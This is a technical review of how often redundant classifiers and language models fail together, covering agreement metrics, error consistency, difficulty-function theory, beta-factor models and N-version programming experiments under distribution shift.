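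That evidence is indirect. The Gaussian task is much simpler than classifying real images, and with more than two classes, two models can both be wrong but give different answers, so agreement no longer determines how often both fail. Agreement can also match accuracy without shared errors, since any model's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its accuracy, though the networks that Baek and colleagues tested were far from perfect.

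### How often ImageNet models fail together

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. It defines the similarity of two models as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. The average similarity was 0.85, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have averaged 0.62.

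Similarity counts shared successes as well as shared failures, but the failures are easy to extract once the two error rates are known:

both wrong = (e₁ + e₂ + similarity − 1) / 2.

The 66 models had an average error rate of 24.4%. Two models with that error rate and a similarity of 0.85 are both wrong on 16.9% of images, compared with 6.0% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 69% of the time.

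When models are highly accurate, they can fail together far more often than independent models would, even if their similarity is only slightly higher. Mania and colleagues also measured 20 CIFAR-10 networks produced by an automatic design search. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% similarity, compared with the 93.8% similarity that independence predicts. By the same formula, two such networks are both wrong on about 1.95% of images instead of 0.10%, or 19 times as often. Networks from one search are probably more alike than networks from separate teams, so this is close to a worst case for a designer who wants diversity.

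Error figures for pairs of models are also not enough to predict how often a larger set will fail together. All 66 ImageNet models were wrong on 4.7% of the test images. Mania and colleagues consider a simple explanation of the overlap, in which every model gets the easy images right and the models err independently on the rest. To match the pair figures above, 35% of images would have to be hard, with each model wrong on 69% of those. All 66 models would then fail together on only about one image in a hundred billion. The researchers acknowledge that errors on the harder images are not independent. An engineer who plans to use three or more classifiers should therefore count how often they all fail together, rather than rely on an average over pairs.

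### Dominance and the straight line

Shared errors can help explain why accuracies fall along a line in the first place. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, base their argument on the dominance probability of a pair, which is the share of inputs that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. For redundancy this is a very useful number, since it is the share of inputs on which the weaker model could rescue the stronger one:

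both wrong = error rate of the stronger model − dominance probability.

If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% erred independently, their dominance probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Among the same 66 ImageNet models, every dominance probability was below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. At 0.05, the 70% model is right on only a quarter of the images that the 80% model gets wrong.

Mania and Sra call a set of models ordered if all its dominance probabilities are zero, meaning that each model correctly classifies every input that the weaker ones do. Take three ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second model gets right everything the first does plus another 10% of the images, and the third adds a further 10%. A shift can make each of these two groups of images more or less common. If it changes both by similar factors, the two gains in accuracy stay in proportion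 and the three points stay close to a straight line.

To measure how much such groups change in practice, the researchers compared ImageNet with its remake, ImageNet-V2. For every set of three models, they counted how often each of the six patterns occurred in which at least one model is right and at least one is wrong. If a pattern covered a share p of the original images, its share of the new images was always between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008. Under changes of that size, the middle model of the three in the example can lie at most 5.5 percentage points from the line through the other two. Real models are only nearly ordered, so the researchers also ran a numerical search that allowed dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, which put the limit at 8.4 points.

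The same paper shows why near-ordering matters. Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and independent errors have dominance probabilities of 0.12 to 0.18. A shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its remake can change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% respectively, which puts the 70% model 16.3 points below the line through the other two.

This argument doesn't let us infer shared errors from accuracies that fall on a line. In the Gaussian task, classifiers with independent errors stay on a line because the shift has a special form. Models that share errors can also leave the line if the shift is large enough. For example, the accuracies of three perfectly ordered models can go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%. Even on the remade CIFAR-10 test set, where accuracies do follow a line, some rare patterns became so much more common that the bound is too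 loose to be useful. Mania and Sra leave open why models are similar.

Their definition of a small shift leaves out the images that all three models get right and those that all three get wrong, because a change in the share of either moves all the points up or down equally. Suppose a shift lowers the three ordered models' accuracies from 60%, 70% and 80% to 30%, 40% and 50%, because they all start to fail on images that they all used to get right. The points stay on a straight line while the rate of joint failure rises from 20% to 50%. A straight line therefore doesn't limit how often the models fail together, although its position does show the loss of accuracy.

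### Error consistency

Raw similarity is hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate models, because two accurate models are both right most of the time whatever their errors look like. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed similarity − expected similarity) / (1 − expected similarity),

where the expected similarity is the value for independent errors. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs. The average figures for the ImageNet models and for the networks from the CIFAR-10 search both correspond to a κ of about 0.60, although the gaps in raw similarity were 0.23 and 0.04.

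Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and ten people per experiment, on three kinds of altered picture: outlines, silhouettes, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. On the shape and texture images, consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.331. Consistency between ResNet-50, a standard network, and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, was 0.711, but between ResNet-50 and people it was only 0.068. Errors were somewhat more consistent among networks from the same design family, but the highest value, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

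A high κ doesn't always mean many extra joint failures. On the outlines, those two networks were right only 24% and 20% of the time, so even with independent errors, both would have been wrong on 61% of the images. Their κ of 0.793 corresponds to both being wrong on about 74%.

κ is noisy when the models are very accurate. If two detectors each make ten errors on 1,000 test inputs, each shared error raises κ by about 0.1. An assessor of safety-critical detectors should report the number of joint failures alongside κ, because a κ of 0.3 may reflect only three shared errors.

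The overlap extends beyond convolutional networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and found that most made similar errors, even when some had learned their features from labelled images and others from unlabelled ones. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that image generators adapted to work as classifiers, such as Imagen, are an exception. On the shape and texture images, their errors were more like people's than like those of conventional classifiers.

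### When language models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

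More accurate models shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models having the same developer. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, accuracy had the smaller association, at 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 for a shared developer and 7.6 for a shared base architecture. In the most striking case, a model from Google and one from Writer, a separate company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Models bought from different suppliers may therefore be effectively the same.

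This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. The table gives two invented pairs of models. Each model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 100% | 33% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1% | 3.3% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 1 |
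| Agreement | 82% | 93.3% |

Pair A gets the highest possible score on Kim and colleagues' measure, even though its models fail together no more often than chance predicts. The models in Pair B always fail together but score only at chance level on that measure. The first row matters if a system needs only one of the two models to be right. The third row matters if the system passes a question to a person whenever the models disagree, because the person never sees a wrong answer that both models give. When detectors have only two possible answers, two wrong models always agree, so the rate in the second row is 100% for every pair and is no use to the assessor.

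Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise error consistency because it treats two different wrong answers as a match. Their alternative, CAPA, has the same form as κ but replaces observed similarity with the probability that the models choose the same option:

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum of p₁(option) × p₂(option),

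where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to each option. Their criticism is fair if the purpose is to find out whether two models work in the same way. For a backup that helps only when it is right, error consistency is closer to what the engineer needs.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test collections. Harder questions increased it only slightly, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. CAPA combines the tendency to fail on the same questions and the tendency to choose the same wrong option, so the trend could come from either or both.

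Two better models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often, because each makes fewer mistakes. Suppose κ is 0.3 for two models with 50% accuracy and 0.6 for two models with 80% accuracy. Both models are wrong on 32.5% of questions in the weaker pair and 13.6% in the stronger pair. If their errors were independent, these rates would be 25% and 4%. The weaker pair therefore fails together 1.3 times as often as it would with independent errors, and the stronger pair 3.4 times as often. If this pattern holds, multiplying error rates becomes a worse way to estimate joint failures as models improve.

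Shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking another model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

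### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A vote among several models helps only if the wrong ones don't outvote the right ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was less accurate, at 84.3%.

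The loss comes from overlap in the models' errors, not from weak members alone. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, and if their errors had been independent, at least eight would have been right on about 98% of the questions. On questions that some models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, which is an average over pairs of models.

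At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the 305 questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively have the answers but voting can't recover them, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions. The figure does show that the models' errors overlap. All 15 models failed together on five questions, whereas with independent errors and the same accuracies they would have done so about once in three billion questions.

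The same study groups the models by how often they choose the same option, and the groups reflect accuracy more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 is closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But accurate models agree mainly because they are both right, so this grouping is a poor guide to shared failures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) grouped 37 language models by their shared wrong answers alone, and found that Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most of Meta's Llama models another. An engineer looking for a backup model should compare models on the questions they get wrong.

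### Faulty questions and labels

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as failing together. Bradley found seven questions on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Similarly, of the five questions on the Colombian test that all 15 models missed, one required a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine.

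Even a few wrong labels can make two models' errors appear to overlap heavily. Suppose two classifiers each have a measured error rate of 5%, but 2% of all labels are wrong and both classifiers give the true answer on those inputs. If their real errors are independent, they still appear to fail together on about 2.1% of inputs, more than eight times the 0.25% expected from multiplying their measured error rates. The effect grows with accuracy, because wrong labels account for a larger share of a good model's measured errors. It may therefore explain part of the finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes.

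Faulty labels are unlikely to explain most of the overlap. Bradley considers questions with faulty labels exceptional, and every pair of his models shared at least 994 wrong answers, with a median of nearly 4,600. But whether redundancy works depends on the inputs that every classifier gets wrong, and these are usually few enough for an expert to check each label by hand.

### Overlap before and after a shift

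Most of these studies measure overlap on a single set of inputs, not before and after a shift. The leaderboard questions and the Colombian test have no defined original distribution to compare with. The altered pictures do differ from the networks' training images, but Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare the networks' errors with one another only on the altered pictures, so their results do not show whether the alterations increased the overlap.

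Mania and Sra's figures for ImageNet and its remake allow a rough estimate of how often two models err together before and after the shift. If two of their models have accuracies of 70% and 75% and a dominance probability of 0.05 (the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger gets wrong), both are wrong on 25% − 5% = 20% of the original images, compared with 7.5% if their errors were independent. If each loses 12 points of accuracy on the remake, a typical loss there, the stronger model is wrong on 37% of the new images. The images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger gets wrong fall into two of the measured patterns, depending on whether a third model is right or wrong, so their share is at most 1.38 × 5% + 2 × 0.8% = 8.5%. Both models are therefore wrong on at least 28.5% of the new images, compared with 15.5% if their errors were independent.

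On this mild shift, the two classifiers fail together more often, and the rate of joint failure stays well above what independence predicts. But the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted one may fall from 2.7 to as little as 1.8, because each classifier's own error rate has risen so much. An assessor who tracked only a chance-corrected measure such as κ could therefore conclude that the overlap had decreased, even though joint failures had become more common.

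## Calculating the probability that all classifiers fail together

Without labelled inputs on which to count joint failures, an assessor can still calculate how often two classifiers fail together, using their estimated accuracies and how often they agree. These figures determine the joint failure rate exactly if there are two possible answers, and to within a factor of two if there are more.

### From accuracy and agreement to joint failure

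On any input, two classifiers are both right, both wrong, or split, with one right and the other wrong. Adding their accuracies counts the inputs that both get right twice and the split inputs once. With two classes, agreement is the same as similarity, the share of inputs that both get right or both get wrong. Since the three shares add up to 1,

both wrong = (1 − accuracy₁ − accuracy₂ + agreement) / 2.

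With more than two classes, the formula gives the lowest possible joint failure rate, which is the actual rate if the two classifiers always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The highest possible rate is twice that, and occurs if they always choose different wrong answers.

If two hypothetical tumour detectors are each 95% accurate on the original data and agree on 95% of images, they are both wrong on (1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 2.5% of images. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 0.25%.

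Now suppose the hospital replaces its scanner, and the assessor has estimated from a larger collection of models that accuracy and agreement both follow a line with a slope of 0.8 and a bias of −0.25 on probit scales. The probit of 0.95 is 1.645, and 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.25 = 1.066. Φ(1.066) is 0.857, so accuracy and agreement both fall from 95% to about 85.7%.

| | Original scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
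| Accuracy of each classifier | 95% | 85.7% |
| Agreement | 95% | 85.7% |
| Both wrong, two classes | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Both wrong, more than two classes | 2.5% to 5% | 7.2% to 14.3% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 0.25% | 2.1% |

The detectors fail together on 7.2% of the new images, about 29 times the 0.25% that an assessor would get by multiplying the original error rates. Higher error rates account for a factor of about 8, and overlap between the errors accounts for a factor of about 3.5. Multiplying the new error rates would therefore still give too low an estimate.

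For more than two classes, the range in the table is too wide to be very useful, because its upper end is each classifier's entire error rate. Knowing how often the two classifiers give the same answer when both are wrong narrows the range. If they agree in 60% of those cases, the average for language models on the HELM leaderboard, the joint failure rate after the shift is 14.3% / 1.6, or about 9%.

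The result is also sensitive to errors in the estimated accuracies. If the assessor overestimates both accuracies by one percentage point, the calculated joint failure rate is one point too low. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line overestimated the accuracy of a 95% model by about four points. If both estimates here were four points too high, the detectors would fail together on 11.2% of images, not 7.2%.

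### Joint misses

The joint failure rate across all images does not determine how often both detectors miss a tumour. If 2% of the original images contain a tumour, the 2.5% on which both detectors are wrong could include all of those images or none of them, so the joint miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

To calculate joint misses, the assessor must measure every quantity in the formula on dangerous cases only, here the images that contain a tumour. Accuracy is then the share of tumours that a detector finds, and agreement is the share of tumour images on which both detectors raise the alarm or neither does. If these figures are also 95%, the probability that both detectors miss a given tumour is 2.5%. To predict this rate after a shift, the assessor must fit the line to tumour images too.

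This restriction removes much of the advantage of working without labels, because someone has to identify which of the new scanner's images contain tumours before anyone can measure agreement on them. Reviewing only the images that at least one detector flagged would not be enough, because any tumour that all the detectors missed is in an unflagged image.

### Adding a third classifier

Suppose a third tumour detector is as accurate as the other two after the shift and agrees with each of them as often as they agree with each other. Every pair is then wrong together on 7.2% of images, but all three could be wrong together on anything from 0% to 7.2%. Counting unanimous answers does not narrow this range, because with two classes the three pairwise agreement rates already determine how often all three agree.

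A majority vote could also be more or less accurate than a single detector, each of which is wrong on 14.3% of images. If all three detectors are wrong whenever any two are, the majority is wrong on 7.2% of images. If exactly two are wrong whenever any of them is, that rises to 21.5%. An assessor needs labels to distinguish these cases.

### Varying conditions and the product rule

Errors that are independent in each of two environments become dependent when the environments are pooled, and the same happens when the weather varies from day to day. Suppose 90% of dangerous cases occur in clear weather, when each detector misses 1%, and 10% occur in fog, when each misses 20%. Within each kind of weather, the misses are independent. The joint miss rate is

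0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.00409, or 0.41%.

The average miss rate of each detector is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.9%, and multiplying that by itself gives 0.084%. The true rate at which both miss is almost five times as high. Fog accounts for 10% of the cases but 69% of each detector's misses, so a miss by one detector is a sign of fog, and the other is also more likely to miss in fog.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the general rule for a system that fails only when both of its programs fail:

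joint failure = product of the average failure rates + covariance between conditions + average covariance within conditions.

A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance between conditions is positive when both programs do worse in the same conditions. In the fog example it is 0.325%, which is the whole difference between 0.084% and 0.41% because the example assumes that the covariance within conditions is zero. In practice the covariance within conditions is probably positive, since some foggy scenes are harder than others. If both detectors failed together on 10% of foggy cases, instead of the 4% expected under independence, the overall joint miss rate would be 1.01%.

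Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator use the condition-by-condition calculation to limit what a developer may claim. A developer who has measured each detector separately in clear weather and in fog could claim a joint miss rate no better than 0.41%. The actual rate could be much worse, and measuring it requires running both detectors on the same cases.

### Difficulty that varies from input to input

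Conditions such as fog group inputs coarsely. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) make the same argument for individual inputs. Their subject was programs written separately to the same specification, but the mathematics applies equally to classifiers.

The central quantity is the difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a program drawn at random from a given development process fails on input x. For classifiers, the process might be a training procedure that uses new random starting values and a new sample of data each time. If 30% of the resulting classifiers misclassify an image, that image has a difficulty of 0.3.

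Suppose a team develops two classifiers independently by this process. On a given input x, each is wrong with probability θ(x), and knowing that one is wrong says nothing more about the other, so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the average error rate, so the product rule predicts a joint failure rate equal to its square. A variance is never negative, so the true rate is at least that high. The two rates are equal only if every input that occurs is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. A low average difficulty does not imply independence, because independence depends only on how much difficulty varies between inputs.

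A small example by Littlewood and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. A program has to handle five kinds of input. The most common kind makes up 99% of inputs, and every program that the process can produce handles it correctly. The other four kinds have difficulties of 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two independently chosen programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% given by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. If one program fails on an input, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the input is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

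The formula gives the average over all the pairs of classifiers that a process could produce. A particular pair may do better than average, and might even share no errors. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair would not refute the theory, just as two heads in a row do not show that a coin is biased. The theory is a reason not to assume independence, but an assessor still has to measure the pair that will be used.

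Littlewood and colleagues regard the difficulty function as practically impossible to estimate for a new program, since that would take many independently written versions. For classifiers it is much more feasible, because a team can train 20 by the same procedure. If k of n classifiers are wrong on a labelled input, the share of pairs in which both are wrong is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The average of this share over a labelled test set estimates the joint failure rate of a typical pair from that procedure. When 4 of 20 classifiers are wrong, the share is 3.2%. Squaring 4/20 would give 4%, which is too high because it also pairs each classifier with itself.

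### Distribution shift as a change in the mix of difficulties

The training process determines θ(x), the difficulty of each input x for the classifiers it produces. A shift that changes only how often each input occurs changes the weights in the average but not θ(x). Joint failure rises when the shift makes inputs that many classifiers get wrong more common. The table repeats the fog example with different shares of foggy cases. For m detectors, the joint miss rate is the mean of θᵐ.

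| Share of cases in fog | Average miss rate | Product for two detectors | Both miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 0.084% | 0.41% | 0.080% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.40% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.80% |

When all the cases are in fog, the detectors' misses are independent again, but joint misses are most frequent. With 10% of cases in fog, adding a third detector cuts joint misses by a factor of only about 5, whereas a detector with a 2.9% miss rate and independent misses would cut them by a factor of 34. The reduction is smaller because nearly all the remaining joint misses are in fog, where the third detector misses one case in five.

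Eckhardt and Lee calculate a similar effect for majority voting, using invented distributions of difficulty. In the mildest, one input in 100,000 has a difficulty of 0.05 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. Nine programs are then enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. In a harsher distribution, seven inputs in 100,000 have a difficulty above zero, up to 0.15. The average program fails 11 times as often, and the same target requires 21 programs.

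Majority voting makes errors more likely on any input with a difficulty above 0.5. If 60% of the classifiers from a process get an image wrong, a vote among three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding voters raises that rate further. A shift could create such images by reversing a spurious correlation that most of the classifiers rely on. If any single detector can raise the alarm, adding detectors still reduces misses. Three detectors that each have a 60% chance of missing an image would all miss it 21.6% of the time.

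Reweighting known difficulties works only for inputs like those already tested. If the new scanner produces images unlike any in the original data, the assessor does not know their difficulty. θ(x) also changes if the shift changes which answer is correct for a given input.

### Classifiers from different development processes

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each program its own. With difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes

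joint failure = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. That happens when inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than the product rule predicts.

Suppose half of all pedestrians are in the dark on open roads and the other half are in daylight beside metal barriers. A camera detector misses 10% in the dark and 1% in daylight. A radar detector misses 1% on open roads and 10% beside barriers. If their misses are independent within each setting, the probability that both miss a pedestrian is 0.1%. Each detector misses 5.5% on average, so the product rule gives 0.30%, and the covariance between their misses is about −0.20%.

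The advantage can disappear after a shift. If 10% of pedestrians now appear in heavy snow, where each detector misses 30%, and the rest remain evenly divided between the two original settings, the joint miss rate rises to 0.99%. The product of the new average miss rates is 0.63%, so the covariance has become positive. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI models that write and check software, Ghanem (2026) notes that independence is a property of a pair under a particular mix of cases, not of either member alone. The covariance also cannot be negative, Ghanem adds, if a single underlying difficulty makes both members worse.

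Littlewood and colleagues doubt that negative covariance has much practical use, because they see no way to justify assuming it for a real system. They mention one experiment in which it occurred but call that case rather contrived. They conclude, more modestly, that two different processes probably never have identical difficulty functions. If the separate failure rates are the same, a pair from different processes should therefore do better on average than a pair from one process.

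### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often allow for shared failures with a single number, β. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, trace the method to the nuclear industry in 1974 and count 20 versions of it. The basic model divides a unit's failure rate λ into two parts:

independent failure rate = (1 − β)λ and common failure rate = βλ.

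A common failure disables every unit at once. If p is the probability that a classifier is wrong on one input, the equivalent formula for a pair is

joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For small p, the first term usually dominates. If p is 1% and β is 10%, the pair fails together on about 0.108% of inputs, almost 11 times the 0.01% that independence gives. Adding a third unit removes most of the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the basic model works well for two units but underestimates the reliability observed in larger systems. Later versions add parameters for failures that disable some but not all of the units.

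Engineers estimate β from records of past failures or by having experts score a system's defences, such as how well its components are separated and how much they differ. The widely used safety standard IEC 61508 includes such a scoring method for hardware failures. Neither method directly measures how often two classifiers trained on similar data are wrong about the same image.

A β measured on ID data depends on how often shared causes of failure occur in that environment, and a shift can change that frequency. In the fog example, an assessor who tested only in clear weather would find that misses are independent and set β to zero. Once 10% of cases are in fog, the actual joint miss rate is 0.41%, which corresponds to a β of about 12%. An assessor who updated the average miss rate but kept β at zero would calculate a joint miss rate of only 0.084%.

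Sometimes β stays nearly the same after a shift. For the two tumour detectors, the value that fits the joint failure rate is 49% before the shift and 46% after it. Applying the original β to the new error rate would predict that they fail together on 7.5% of images, close to the actual 7.2%. But the assessor cannot know in advance that β will be stable, because that depends on agreement falling along the same line as accuracy.

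### Experiments with separately written programs

The best-known experiments on this theory test whether developing ordinary computer programs separately is enough to make their failures independent. Their numbers should not be applied to classifiers. Programs fail because of particular coding mistakes, often on very rare inputs, whereas a classifier may be wrong on several percent of ordinary inputs. The experiments also draw all their tests from a fixed source, so they do not measure the effect of a distribution shift. Many studies have measured overlap in classifiers' errors too, including *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025).

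*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

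Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently at their individual rates. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

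Some of the shared failures occurred because different programmers had the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the specification required. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, depending on their order. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

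Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were still about ten times as reliable as single programs, averaged over every possible group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been roughly 600 times at the measured failure rates. Reliability also varied widely between groups, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson say that their result does not mean redundancy fails, only that it may improve reliability less than a calculation assuming independence predicts.

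*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, using five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on the million inputs that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

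Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed on some inputs, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

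Majority voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it to about 0.3. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting could not correct the common geometrical mistake when two of the three programs had made it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. There is therefore good evidence that voting is useful here, but mainly as protection against an unusually bad program.

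In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five languages. They counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. A majority vote among five solutions raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement they calculated would occur if the solutions failed independently. The share was 43% for votes among three solutions, and below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model.

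The calculation behind these percentages treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, if some tests are harder than others, even solutions developed independently would fall short of that standard. The shortfall therefore does not show how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from the problems themselves. Comparing the groups is more informative, because mixing models clearly recovered more of the possible improvement than using one model repeatedly. The choice of models also mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

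## Choosing classifiers whose failures overlap less

A backup classifier can differ from the original by as little as the random seed or as much as the physical sensor. Bigger differences usually make the two classifiers' failures overlap less, but some that look big, such as a new network architecture, have fairly little effect.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured several kinds of change on one scale. They compared ResNet-50, which classified 76.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, with other models of similar accuracy. For each pair they report the error inconsistency, which is the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right. Since this is 1 minus the models' similarity, the earlier formula for joint failure, with error rates e₁ and e₂, becomes

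both wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − error inconsistency) / 2.

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the published figures.

| Second model | Main difference from ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Exactly one right | Both wrong | ResNet-50's errors that the second model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19.4% | 17% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 17.6% | 25% |
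| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 17.1% | 27% |
| SimCLR | Training method | 75.6% | 12.8% | 17.6% | 25% |
| CLIP-L, without ImageNet training | Method and data | 76.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% | 46% |
| ALIGN, without ImageNet training | Method and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 12.5% | 47% |

If their errors were independent, ResNet-50 and a second model would both be wrong on about 6% of images, and the second model would correctly classify about three-quarters of the images ResNet-50 gets wrong. A second ResNet-50 trained with a new random seed gets only 17% of those images right. A model with a different architecture gets about a quarter right. ALIGN, which like CLIP learned from images paired with text, gets nearly half right, but it and ResNet-50 still fail together about twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

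The order of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. For the pairs where Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted the images that both models misclassified, the counts are lower than the models' accuracies and error inconsistencies imply. The test images also come from the same source as ResNet-50's training images, so the table does not show how much the errors overlap after a shift.

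### New seeds and new architectures after a shift

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether combining several networks protects against a shift better than using one. The researchers trained five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data. They formed each ensemble by averaging the class probabilities from four copies.

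The ensembles were more accurate than their members, but they followed the same linear relation between ID accuracy and accuracy after the shift as single models. On CINIC-10 and ImageNet-V2, the coefficients of the lines fitted to ensembles and to single models differed by at most 1%. The result also held for ensembles of four models with similar accuracy, whose architectures and training settings could differ. An ensemble therefore does better than its members after a shift, but only about as well as a single network with the same ID accuracy as the ensemble.

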